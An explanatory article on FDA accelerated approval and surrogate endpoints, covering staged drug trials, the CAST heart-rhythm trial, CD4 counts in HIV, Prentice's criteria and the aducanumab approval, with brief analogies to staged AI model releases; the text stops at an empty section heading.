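# Accelerated approval and emergency authorization: early release on shortened evidence, in medicine and in AI

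## How drugs are tested in stages, and four ways to save time

Accelerated approval and emergency use authorization (EUA) are two legal routes by which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can release a medical product before the usual evidence is complete. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on an early measurement, such as tumour shrinkage, but requires the company to run further trials afterwards. An EUA temporarily permits the use of an unapproved product, or an approved product for an unapproved use, during a declared emergency. Both routes make products available sooner, but with less known about them. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) face a related choice when they decide how long to observe a new model before releasing it to more people.

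What the two routes leave out only makes sense against the ordinary sequence.

### One drug, ten years

Suppose a company is developing a pill for chronic kidney disease, in which the kidneys fail slowly over years. The company is the sponsor, which means it runs the trials and applies to the FDA. It spends about two years on laboratory and animal tests, looking for toxic effects and a safe starting dose. It then sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the first human study. The agency has 30 days to object. It can impose a "clinical hold" if the risk to volunteers looks unreasonable, though *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research, calls such holds rare.

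Human testing before sale has three phases. In phase I, doctors give rising doses to a small group to learn how much of the drug a body tolerates. The group is usually healthy volunteers, but cancer drugs go straight to patients. In phase II, doctors give the drug to people with the disease and look for early signs of an effect and common short-term side effects. Phase III is the large trial that has to show whether the drug helps, and it supplies most of the safety data. FDA reviewers then go through the whole file, and monitoring continues after the drug goes on sale.

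| Stage | People in the trials | Typical length | The invented pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animals | None | Varies | 2 years |
| Phase I | 20 to 100 | Several months | 1 year |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 2 years |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 4 years |
| FDA review | No new patients | 6 to 10 months | 1 year |
| After sale (phase IV) | Several thousand | Open-ended | From year 10 |

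The typical figures come from the FDA, with those for review taken from its *Step 4*. The invented pill's times are towards the slow end because they include preparing for each trial and writing it up afterwards.

The FDA estimates that about 70 percent of drugs pass from phase I to phase II, 33 percent of those go on to phase III, and 25 to 30 percent of those get through phase III. At these rates, six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase I get through all three phases. The percentages are rough, since the agency does not explain how it arrived at them, but they matter for any scheme that releases drugs early. On these numbers, a drug with encouraging phase II results is still more likely to drop out than to succeed.

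### What a trial has to rule out

Some patients improve without treatment. Others feel better because they expect to, and a hopeful doctor may record an improvement that hasn't happened. A trial therefore needs a control group of patients who resemble the treated ones but do not get the drug. The FDA's *Drug Study Designs* lists the influences that the comparison must separate from the drug's effect, including spontaneous change, other treatments and the observer's expectations.

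Randomization means that chance alone decides who gets the pill, so the two groups differ only by luck, even in ways nobody thought to measure. The control group in the kidney trial takes a placebo, an inactive pill that looks the same. The trial is also blinded, meaning that neither patients nor doctors know who has which pill. Blinding can fail if a drug has noticeable effects that tell patients which group they are in. The FDA's current draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), gives the example of such a drug in a trial that measures how far patients can walk in six minutes. Patients who know they have the real drug may try harder.

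Sponsors can compare a drug with a placebo, another treatment, a different dose or no treatment, and sometimes with past patients. Comparing with past patients gives weak evidence unless doctors know very well how the disease progresses without treatment. It can work, for instance, where tumours almost never shrink on their own.

The trial also needs an endpoint, which is the outcome it measures. A clinical endpoint directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives. Examples include survival time, heart attacks and the severity of symptoms that patients report. For the kidney pill, the endpoint is kidney failure or death. The FDA prefers clinical endpoints when they are feasible.

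Even if the pill does nothing, one group will do slightly better than the other by luck. A result is statistically significant when luck alone would rarely produce it. The common threshold is a "one-sided significance level of 0.025", which means a useless drug would pass about one trial in 40. A very large trial can find a statistically significant benefit that is too small for any patient to care about, so the FDA also asks whether the effect is clinically meaningful.

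The law calls all this "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, meaning adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. Congress added the requirement in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness, left thousands of children abroad with missing or shortened limbs. Until then, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, a company did not have to prove that a drug worked, and it could start selling the drug if the agency failed to act within 60 days.

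The amount of evidence that counts as substantial has been shifting, and with it the ordinary standard against which early release is compared. According to the FDA's 2019 draft of the same guidance, the agency long read the law as requiring at least two trials, each convincing on its own. A useless drug with a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. A second trial with a different design also helps to expose flaws hidden in the first. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", meaning supporting data such as trials in a closely related disease. (This is different from a confirmatory trial, which must verify a drug's benefit after accelerated approval.) The 2026 draft makes the one-trial option central. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence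 of Effectiveness* (2026), reads this as a new default that could leave the FDA having to justify any demand for a second trial.

### Why the order matters

Each stage limits how many people take the drug before the next result is in. Suppose a drug seriously harms one person in twenty within weeks. A phase I trial that gives it to 80 people will almost certainly reveal the problem, since the chance that none of them is harmed is under 2 percent. About four people will be harmed. Starting with 3,000 patients would harm about 150.

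The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide because the safety data were thin, so it did not go on sale in the United States, but it still harmed Americans through loosely run testing. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* recounts that while the application was pending, the company gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 physicians, who gave them to roughly 20,000 patients. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported deformed infants. No law required the doctors to follow up with their patients or even record what they had prescribed. The 1962 amendments required sponsors to send the FDA a detailed plan before a clinical study and report findings during it.

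The second reason for the order is that the earlier phases make a phase III success more reliable. The FDA points out that the risk of a false conclusion depends partly on how likely the drug was to work before the trial began. Suppose sponsors take 1,000 untried drugs straight into phase III, 100 of them work, and a trial detects a working drug 80 percent of the time. The trials yield 80 true successes and about 22 false ones, because one in 40 of the 900 ineffective drugs succeeds by chance. More than a fifth of the successes are false. If the earlier phases first screen out enough ineffective drugs that half the candidates work, 1,000 trials yield 400 true successes and about 12 false ones, and the false share falls to 3 percent.

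Testing drugs in stages has a downside. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the 1962 amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade after. Critics blamed the law for the drop and for higher drug prices. We can't tell from the counts alone how much patients lost, because some of the missing drugs would have been useless ones that the new test was meant to stop.

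Most of that delay comes before the agency opens the file. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe the FDA's system as mandatory testing tied to a veto. The firm must experiment, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may go on. Firms test more than they otherwise would because the regulator's bar is probably higher than their own. The main cost, they note, lies in the experiments and not in the agency's decision. For the invented pill, the FDA's review takes one year of the ten, and a quicker review saves only months. Under the FDA's *Priority Review*, the goal for a decision drops from ten months to six, so saving years requires changing the trials.

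### Four ways to save time

There are four ways to save time, and they are easy to compare using the pill's four-year phase III. That phase consists of six months of preparation, six months of enrolment, and three years of follow-up after the last patient joins.

Substitution means measuring an outcome that appears earlier. Diseased kidneys leak protein into the urine, and a drug that protects them might reduce the leak within months, long before anyone's kidneys fail. Protein in the urine would then be a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in that researchers expect to predict the clinical endpoint. If the sponsor applies on a six-month protein reading, it saves two and a half years and can sell the pill after seven and a half. But it won't know whether patients with better urine tests avoid kidney failure. The last patients to join will also have taken the pill for only six months, so unless the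 trial continues, the sponsor will have had less time to watch for side effects.

Postponement moves a test to after release. The sponsor sells the pill on its phase II results and runs all of phase III later, which saves four years and puts the pill on sale after six. This saves the most time but leaves the largest gap in evidence on the day of sale, because nobody has yet seen a large randomized comparison and less common side effects have had little chance to show up. The trial can still supply that evidence later, but only if someone finishes it. By then, patients have been taking a drug that, by the FDA's rough figures, had less than a one in three chance of getting through phase III.

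Truncation keeps the same endpoint and the same patients but shortens the observation period, the time researchers watch people on the drug before more people get it. A sponsor that watches for eighteen months instead of three years saves a year and a half, but it does not learn whether the benefit lasts beyond eighteen months or what harms appear only after that. The trial will also have fewer kidney failures to count, so it is more likely to miss a real benefit unless the sponsor enrols more patients. The FDA warns that a trial long enough to prove effectiveness may still be too short to show that a drug is safe.

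Overlap means running steps in parallel. The sponsor recruits hospitals and makes tablets for phase II while phase I is still going, which saves six months, and does the same for phase III during phase II, which saves another six. The FDA reads finished parts of the application while the last trial is winding up, which saves six more. The total is a year and a half, the same as truncation saved, but the drug goes on sale with as much evidence as it would have had after ten years. The sponsor risks losing money, because if phase II fails, it will have paid for phase III tablets and hospital contracts it will never use.

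Overlapping the preparation and paperwork saves time without a drawback, but overlapping the trials themselves has one. Under the federal regulation, published online as the eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, the phases generally run in sequence but "may overlap". If a phase III trial starts before phase II has reported, just as much is known about the drug by the time it goes on sale, but more volunteers are exposed to it before the phase II results are in.

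When a sponsor combines methods, the time savings do not simply add up. For example, if phase III takes place after the drug goes on sale, shortening it does not bring the sale date forward.

Accelerated approval combines substitution with postponement. The drug goes on sale on the basis of an early measurement, and results from the trial that checks its clinical benefit may come later. The FDA notes that the sponsor must still provide substantial evidence, though this may be evidence of an effect on the surrogate. Emergency authorization, which has a lower legal standard, relied mainly on truncation and postponement during the Covid-19 pandemic. Vaccine makers added overlap by manufacturing doses before their trial results were available. AI developers also widen access in steps, often from their own staff to outside testers and then to the public, and must decide how long to watch at each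 step.

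## Approving a drug on an early measurement

Accelerated approval grew out of the AIDS epidemic. In October 1988, activists from the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) occupied the FDA's headquarters near Washington. Their main goal was "getting drugs into bodies", according to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025). The only approved AIDS drug, AZT, had severe side effects and only delayed death. Someone who expects to die within two years cannot wait four years for a trial's results, and has less reason than most people to fear a drug's unknown side effects. The activists wanted patients to be free to take that risk while the trials were still running.

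Counting deaths was slow, but researchers could measure patients' CD4 cells sooner. HIV destroys these white blood cells, which the immune system depends on, so a falling count is a sign that the disease is advancing. In 1991 the FDA approved a second drug, ddI, based on this measure. In *Access Versus Answers*, the activist Mark Harrington (1996) describes the trial behind the decision. Patients who stayed on AZT kept losing CD4 cells, while those who switched to ddI had gained about fifteen per cubic millimetre of blood by the eighth week. That is a small gain, since healthy people have at least several hundred.

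The FDA approved ddI, and in 1992 a related drug, ddC, without any special rule. It created the formal accelerated approval route that December. Most people who commented on the proposal supported it, but one objected that relying on unproven surrogates would substitute belief for evidence. In the preamble to *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992), the FDA replied that it had long approved blood pressure drugs because they lower blood pressure, without waiting to see whether they prevented strokes. The new rule extended this practice to surrogates with weaker support, provided that the sponsor ran further trials. Another commenter wanted to call the route "conditional approval", but the FDA declined because the rule's aim was speed, not the conditions. A drug approved this way legally has full approval for marketing.

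Congress wrote accelerated approval into law in 1997. In 2012 it told the FDA to consider how severe, rare or common a condition is, and whether patients have other treatments. In findings printed with the U.S. Code, it also encouraged the agency to use "a broad range of surrogate or clinical endpoints", which might mean fewer, smaller or shorter trials. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) counts 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. Sponsors first used the route for HIV and other infections, then heavily for cancer, and now often for rare diseases. It also lets small companies start earning revenue sooner. Some of their drugs might not exist otherwise, because the ordinary trials would cost too much or be too hard to organize.

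### What the law requires

To qualify, a drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Accelerated Approval of New Drugs for Serious or Life-Threatening Illnesses* (2011) gives the examples of a drug that helps patients who do not respond to the available treatment or cannot tolerate it, and a drug that works better than that treatment. The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* also requires the drug to have an effect on an endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit.

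That endpoint is usually a surrogate, but it can also be an intermediate clinical endpoint, which measures something that matters to patients and can be seen earlier than death or irreversible harm. The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), its draft guidance on accelerated approval, describes a treatment for cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, a brain disease in boys. The agency approved the treatment based on survival without major disability at 24 months, and the sponsor then had to show that the benefit lasted.

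The usual standard of substantial evidence still applies to the drug's effect on the surrogate, which the sponsor has to prove in adequate and well-controlled trials. The evidence that changing the surrogate helps patients does not have to meet the same standard, and the statute lets the agency rely on other kinds, such as population studies and the biology of the disease.

The statute doesn't define "reasonably likely" as a numerical probability, and the FDA calls the decision "a matter of judgment". If the phrase meant a 70 percent chance, about three in ten drugs approved this way would not help, even if every trial were flawless. Reviewers can also disagree about the same marker, as they did over amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease.

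The agency sorts markers by the strength of the evidence behind them. Blood pressure is a validated surrogate, because many different drugs that lower it have also reduced strokes and heart disease, so it can support regular approval. A rise in haemoglobin of more than one gram per decilitre after 24 weeks is reasonably likely to predict that people with sickle cell disease will feel or function better, so it can support accelerated approval. Many other markers can support neither. Body temperature is one, because a drug can reduce a patient's fever without treating the infection that causes it.

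### How a surrogate can mislead

Take the kidney pill again, with protein in the urine as the surrogate. The sponsor is relying on a causal chain:

pill → less protein in the urine → fewer kidney failures

The surrogate works if protein leakage is a step toward kidney failure and the pill affects the kidneys through that step. AI developers make a similar assumption when they treat a benchmark score as a sign of how a model will behave in use.

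An improved urine test does not show that a drug protects the kidneys if the protein leak is only a symptom of kidney damage. Patients who leak more protein would still do worse, so a doctor could use the test to predict who will get sicker. But a pill that stopped the leak would improve the test result without treating the damage. The FDA cites HDL cholesterol as a warning. Its level correlates with heart disease, but drugs that raised it did not bring the expected benefits.

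The pill might also do harm in another way. Suppose it does protect the kidneys but also causes heart attacks. The urine test results would look excellent and could never reveal the problem, because the heart attacks have nothing to do with the kidneys. In its 1992 preamble, the FDA warned that a drug could have a smaller benefit and a larger harm than expected, and that only large, long trials would reveal this.

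Or the pill might help in another way, perhaps by reducing inflammation in the kidney without changing the leak. The drug would then look ineffective on the surrogate, and the sponsor may drop a useful drug. Nobody is likely to notice the mistake, because no one runs a long trial of a drug that seemed to fail a short one.

Even if improving the early measurement can benefit patients, a drug may improve it too little or too briefly to matter. The agency may therefore expect an effect of a certain size, particularly when the drug has serious risks.

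### The heart-rhythm drugs

In the best-known failure, cardiologists had good reason to trust the surrogate, which was the suppression of premature heartbeats. Many heart attack survivors have these extra beats, which are a risk factor for sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them. The FDA had approved flecainide in 1985 for a more dangerous rhythm disorder, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. Nobody had shown that suppressing premature beats after a heart attack saved lives.

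The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test whether suppressing premature heartbeats with drugs reduced deaths. The investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, then randomized only the 1,727 whose premature beats a drug had suppressed. The surrogate had therefore already responded in every patient who entered the comparison with placebo. The *Preliminary report* (1989) explains that the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months because too many patients on them were dying. In the final count, summarized in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3 percent), against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

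Most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent. There were 43 such deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were about equally common in both groups. A doctor with twenty patients on flecainide would therefore have seen steadier heart traces, no unusual symptoms and perhaps one extra death in ten months, among people who already had heart disease. Only comparing deaths with those in a placebo group could reveal the harm. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused it.

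A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the study, but the investigators ended that part too in 1992 after more deaths among patients taking it. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, doctors went on to apply the result to many heart conditions that CAST had not studied, which risks reading too much into it. But CAST does show that a drug can succeed completely on a plausible surrogate and still kill patients. When the FDA created accelerated approval, it cited CAST in the 1992 preamble as perhaps the most noteworthy example of a surrogate that failed.

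### The mixed success of CD4 counts

CD4 counts have a better, though imperfect, record. They correctly indicated that ddI would help patients. A year after the FDA approved the drug, the same trial confirmed that patients who switched to it did better than those who stayed on AZT. The benefit was modest, and ddI occasionally caused fatal inflammation of the pancreas.

Small studies of surrogate markers had suggested that AZT plus ddC might work better than AZT alone, but a 1993 trial found no such advantage in patients who had already taken AZT. The same marker had therefore predicted correctly for ddI but not for ddC, a drug in the same family. One possible reason is that ddC's effect on CD4 cells was, if anything, weaker than ddI's, which was already small.

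The next family of drugs, the protease inhibitors, had a much larger effect on the markers. In many patients, the amount of virus in the blood fell by 99 percent or more and CD4 counts rose. In February 1996 Abbott Laboratories announced that its protease inhibitor, ritonavir, had halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS. Within weeks the FDA gave accelerated approval to a rival, indinavir, on surrogate data alone. Ritonavir's survival result supported the use of the surrogate for this family of drugs, support that ddI and ddC had lacked. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count the HIV drugs among the great successes of accelerated approval, along with imatinib for chronic myeloid leukaemia.

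The ritonavir trial measured deaths partly because activists had insisted on it. By 1994 Harrington and some allies thought drugs were reaching patients without anyone learning how to use them. They asked the FDA not to invite an early application for another protease inhibitor, saquinavir, which made other activists furious. An ACT UP veteran makes the same point in The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, writing that the movement had pushed for accelerated approval, then realized that "access to drugs alone was insufficient to save our lives".

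Harrington also argues that a fast answer did not require a surrogate, because a much larger trial of ddI would have shown the clinical benefit in six months instead of three years. This is plausible, since if patients die at a steady rate, six times as many patients produce the same number of deaths in a sixth of the time. Enlarging the trial works for a common disease that kills quickly, as AIDS did then. It works badly for the kidney pill, because hardly anyone's kidneys fail in the first six months, and not at all for a rare disease with a few hundred patients.

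### Prentice's criteria

CD4 counts and premature beats both looked sensible beforehand, so researchers need some way of checking a surrogate that doesn't depend on how sensible it looks. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test. Call the treatment Z, the surrogate S and the true outcome T, and write f(T | Z) for the pattern of outcomes among patients whose treatment we know. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* sets out four criteria:

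- The treatment affects the outcome: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
- The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
- The outcome depends on the surrogate: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
- Once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

The last criterion matters most. Suppose that 10 percent of patients with a small protein leak develop kidney failure, as do 30 percent of those with a large leak. On placebo, 20 percent of patients have a small leak, so 26 percent overall develop kidney failure. On the pill, 70 percent have a small leak, and the overall figure drops to 16 percent. If the rates within each leak size are the same on the pill as on placebo, the urine test accounts for the whole benefit, and the pill meets the criterion.

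Suppose the pill also damages kidneys in a way that does not affect the leak, so that 30 percent of patients who take it reach kidney failure regardless of their urine test results, compared with 26 percent on placebo. The pill still improves urine test results in half the patients, even though it causes more kidney failure overall. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

The test requires a surrogate to capture a treatment's entire effect on the true outcome, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes as a very high and probably unrealistic standard. The test is also hard to use because it needs a trial that has already measured the true outcome, and by then nobody needs a surrogate for that drug. A marker can also pass for one treatment and fail for another.

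Comparing patients who have the same leak has a subtler problem. A placebo patient with a small leak probably had mild disease all along, while a pill patient with the same reading may have severe disease that the pill is masking. Randomization made the two groups alike at the start, but patients matched on a later reading can still differ in how sick they are. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that when the surrogate and the outcome share a cause, such as disease severity, the surrogate can satisfy the criteria without any causal link between the drug's effects on the two.

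### Comparing whole trials

A different approach keeps the randomized groups intact by comparing whole trials. Researchers collect finished trials of several drugs and take two numbers from each: the drug's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. They then fit a straight line:

effect on outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate

R squared is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the fitted line accounts for. It ranges from 0, where the surrogate effect doesn't help predict the outcome effect, to 1, where it predicts it perfectly. Here are five invented trials for each of two families of kidney drugs, with every effect given as a percentage reduction compared with placebo.

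| Trial | Protein leak, both families | Kidney failure, family A | Kidney failure, family B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | 30 | 14 | 25 |
| 4 | 40 | 22 | 9 |
| 5 | 50 | 23 | 22 |

For family A, the line is 0.6 + 0.48 × the fall in leak, and R squared is 0.94. For family B, it is 9 + 0.2 × the fall in leak, and R squared is 0.14. If a new drug cuts the leak by 35 percent, the lines predict a fall in kidney failure of about 17 percent for a drug in family A and 16 percent for one in family B. The predictions are almost the same, but the one for family A deserves much more trust, because no trial in that family missed its line by much more than 2 percentage points, while one in family B missed by 10.

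The starting value of each line is the expected effect of a drug that did nothing to the leak. For family B, that is a 9 percent cut in kidney failure, which suggests that these drugs help by some other path. Real analyses are less certain, because every trial's result has a margin of error and five trials are too few to estimate a line precisely.

A marker can predict individual patients' outcomes very well and still fail this test. Patients with more premature heartbeats were at greater risk, but suppressing those beats with encainide or flecainide increased the risk. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a 2022 paper, reports that candidate surrogates in cancer usually predict patients' outcomes, but that a treatment's effect on the surrogate less often predicts its effect on the outcome across trials. For instance, a treatment may leave more patients with no detectable tumour at surgery without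 extending survival.

Researchers often explain such results by suggesting that a drug acts differently on the original tumour and on cancer that has spread. According to the 2022 paper, this is speculation, and the data can be explained without it. Direct effects of the drug and shared causes are enough to produce the gap. The gap can also arise when doctors respond to the marker by giving extra therapy to patients whose tumours have not gone, which shrinks the difference in survival.

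### The FDA's current position

According to the FDA's 2024 draft guidance, the strongest support for a surrogate typically comes from studies of treatments that improved a clinical outcome, where larger changes in the surrogate went with larger improvements. Evidence from a closely related drug counts for more. Such evidence requires several completed trials with clinical outcomes, and a disease with several successful trials often has decent treatments already. Accelerated approval exists mainly for diseases without them. For these diseases, the agency weighs animal studies, population data and whatever clinical results exist, and relies more heavily on understanding how the disease works.

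Under the draft guidance, sponsors should normally supply clinical data to support the link between surrogate and benefit. Showing that a drug is biologically active is not enough. The draft allows exceptions for some rare diseases, particularly for gene therapies, if the other evidence is compelling. It also rules out accelerated approval where a proper trial to verify the benefit would be infeasible. A sponsor with a new surrogate can ask for an early meeting about it, but must bring preliminary human data showing that the drug affects the surrogate. Al-Faruque (2024) reports in *Accelerated approval* that the draft would replace the accelerated approval part of guidance from 2014. It was still a draft in April 2026.

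The agency's June 2026 draft on substantial evidence is more demanding about what a trial measures. The FDA calls a clinical endpoint "preferred when feasible" and a surrogate "an alternative approach". A sponsor that chooses a surrogate has to justify it with scientific evidence on how drug effects on the surrogate relate to drug effects on a clinical endpoint. The trial-level test requires similar evidence, and a simple correlation between the two endpoints across patients would not be enough.

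The law firm Arnold & Porter thinks this wording could signal a broader shift against accelerated approval if it stays in the final version. There is little evidence of that so far. The same passage confirms that reasonably likely surrogates can still support accelerated approval, and guidance cannot change the statute. Sponsors also tend to use accelerated approval where clinical endpoints are hard to measure in time, so a preference for those endpoints "when feasible" may change little. Much depends on whether reviewers consider a five-year survival trial feasible.

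## The approval of aducanumab

In June 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (sold as Aduhelm), using the amount of amyloid in patients' brains as the surrogate endpoint. Two years earlier, Biogen had stopped both of its phase III trials because the drug looked unlikely to help. None of the FDA's outside advisers had backed approval, and the agency's statisticians opposed it. Biogen has since given up the drug. But later trials of similar drugs have partly supported the FDA's case for using amyloid as a surrogate endpoint, so the decision is harder to judge than its poor reputation suggests.

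### The amyloid hypothesis

People with Alzheimer's disease slowly lose their memory and then the ability to look after themselves. Clumps of amyloid, or plaques, build up in their brains, sometimes decades before the first symptoms. Under the amyloid hypothesis, this build-up sets off the rest of the disease, including tangles of another protein, tau, and the death of nerve cells. The hoped-for chain is:

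aducanumab → less amyloid → slower decline

This reasoning can fail in the same places as the reasoning behind the kidney pill. Amyloid might be a by-product of the disease, or it might start the damage but no longer matter by the time a patient has symptoms. In *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong*, the biostatistician Emerson (2022) counts 26 anti-amyloid drugs that failed between 2002 and 2014.

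Supporters of the hypothesis argued that the failed trials had not properly tested it. *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer’s Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022), the main account of Biogen's trials, points out that the earlier antibodies had not cleared plaques in phase III. Those trials had also enrolled people with more advanced disease, and some with no amyloid.

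Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid plaques. *Second-generation anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's disease* describes Biogen's phase I trial of the drug in 197 people with early Alzheimer's. Higher doses removed more amyloid, and patients on them seemed to decline more slowly. But the trial mainly tested safety, and many patients dropped out. Biogen started phase III in 2015, while this trial was still running. Emerson thinks that was a mistake, because the company did not yet have the safety data it needed to choose a dose.

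### Two identical trials

The phase III trials, ENGAGE and EMERGE, had the same design. ENGAGE started slightly earlier and enrolled 1,647 patients, and EMERGE enrolled 1,638. All patients were aged 50 to 85, with mild symptoms and amyloid visible on a brain scan. They were randomly assigned to receive a low dose, a high dose or a placebo by infusion every four weeks for 76 weeks.

Biogen's main endpoint was a clinical measure, the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes, rather than amyloid. According to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease*, a clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then rates six areas such as memory, judgment and personal care. Each is rated from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe impairment), for a total of 0 to 18. Biogen expected patients on placebo to worsen by about 2 points in 18 months and hoped the drug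 would reduce that decline by half a point.

Biogen changed the high dose partway through the trials. About two-thirds of the patients carried a gene variant, APOE ε4, that makes brain swelling on the drug more likely. Biogen at first limited carriers in the high-dose group to 6 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, while non-carriers got 10. In March 2017, after collecting more safety data, it raised the carriers' dose to 10 as well. By then ENGAGE had enrolled about 200 more patients than EMERGE, so fewer of its patients could get the full dose for long.

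### How a futility analysis works

In a futility analysis, statisticians estimate partway through a trial how likely it is to succeed if it continues. The sponsor can stop the trial if the chance is too small, which spares patients infusions and scans that would do them no good. But the estimate depends on a guess about results that haven't come in yet.

Biogen planned each trial to be large enough to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a true benefit of half a point. In a trial that size, the average benefit must reach about 0.30 points to be statistically significant. Suppose that in the first half of the data from a hypothetical trial A of the same size, patients on the drug do 0.25 points better than those on placebo. The second half must then average about 0.35 points for the result to be significant. If the drug keeps working as well as it has so far, the chance of that is about 32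 percent.

Suppose that in its twin, trial B, patients on the drug do 0.05 points worse than those on placebo. Statisticians who expect both trials to show the same effect will average the results and predict a benefit of 0.10 points for the remaining patients. Trial A's chance of success falls to 12 percent, and trial B's is below 1 percent. If the cutoff is 20 percent, the sponsor stops both. But if trial A's remaining patients were on a higher dose with a benefit of 0.40 points, its true chance of success was 58 percent.

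In December 2018, when about half the patients had reached 18 months, an outside firm pooled data from Biogen's two aducanumab trials to predict the remaining results. The predicted chance of success fell below the 20 percent cutoff for both trials, and Biogen stopped them on 21 March 2019. Budd Haeberlein and colleagues say the prediction failed because it rested on two false assumptions, that the drug would work equally well in both trials and that it would do so in patients who enrolled early and late.

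Emerson thinks Biogen should have foreseen this. If the drug worked and a higher dose worked better, raising the dose in 2017 made the early patients' results a poor predictor of the later patients' results. He would have dropped the futility analysis at that point. He also thinks the cutoff was far too high. Under the rule he usually recommends, Biogen would have stopped the trials only if both had less than a 1.5 percent chance of success.

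### A benefit in one trial

Patients had kept coming in for tests between December and March, so Biogen now had more data than the outside firm had used. About six months after stopping the trials, the company announced that patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined more slowly than those on placebo, although ENGAGE had still failed.

| | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| High dose compared with placebo | 0.39 points less decline (22 percent), p = 0.012 | 0.03 points more decline (2 percent), p = 0.83 |
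| Low dose compared with placebo | 15 percent less decline, p = 0.09 | Slightly less decline, similar to EMERGE |

Here p is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the drug did nothing. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 0.05.

In EMERGE, patients on placebo worsened by 1.74 points and those on the high dose by 1.35. If decline is steady, the drug delayed it by about four months over a year and a half. The smallest possible change in a patient's score is half a point, so the average benefit of 0.39 points was less than one step. The FDA's clinical reviewers argued that any change on this scale matters to a patient. They also pointed to a measure of daily activities, on which the drug slowed decline by 40 percent.

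Emerson notes that stopping the trials early made the estimate less precise, since they ended with about three-quarters of the planned statistical information, but that the estimate can still be interpreted in the usual way. Only 55 percent of patients had completed the study, so the analysis depended on assumptions about how the others would have fared.

A larger problem is that one of Biogen's two trials failed. If the drug had no effect, a difference as large as the one in the successful trial, EMERGE, would occur in either direction about 1.2 percent of the time. With two trials, the chance of at least one such result is about 2.4 percent. Averaging the two high-dose results gives a benefit of only 0.18 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 points of harm to 0.39 points of benefit. The combined evidence therefore slightly favours the drug but falls short of the usual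 standard for statistical significance.

Anyone who relies on EMERGE therefore has to explain away the ENGAGE result, with explanations proposed only after the results were known. The leading one was that fewer ENGAGE patients had received the full dose. ENGAGE patients who received many full doses appeared to do better than similar patients on placebo. But this group was not random, because it included only patients who had tolerated the drug and stayed in the trial, and they may have been healthier to begin with.

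### Brain swelling and bleeding

Aducanumab often causes swelling or small bleeds in the brain, which doctors find on scans. In *Amyloid-Related Imaging Abnormalities in 2 Phase 3 Studies Evaluating Aducanumab*, Salloway, Chalkias and colleagues report one or both in 41 percent of patients who took the 10-milligram dose. Swelling alone affected 35 percent, compared with about 3 percent on placebo. About a quarter of those with swelling had symptoms, most often headache and sometimes confusion. The swelling nearly always cleared up, but 1.4 percent of patients on this dose had a serious case.

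These side effects could have weakened the blinding, since patients who had extra scans and missed infusions may have guessed that they were getting the drug. Biogen tried to prevent this by using separate raters who did not know about the scans. FDA reviewers found similar results in EMERGE patients with and without swelling or bleeding. That makes unblinding a less likely explanation for the benefit, though some officials remained worried.

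### The FDA's clinical and statistical reviewers

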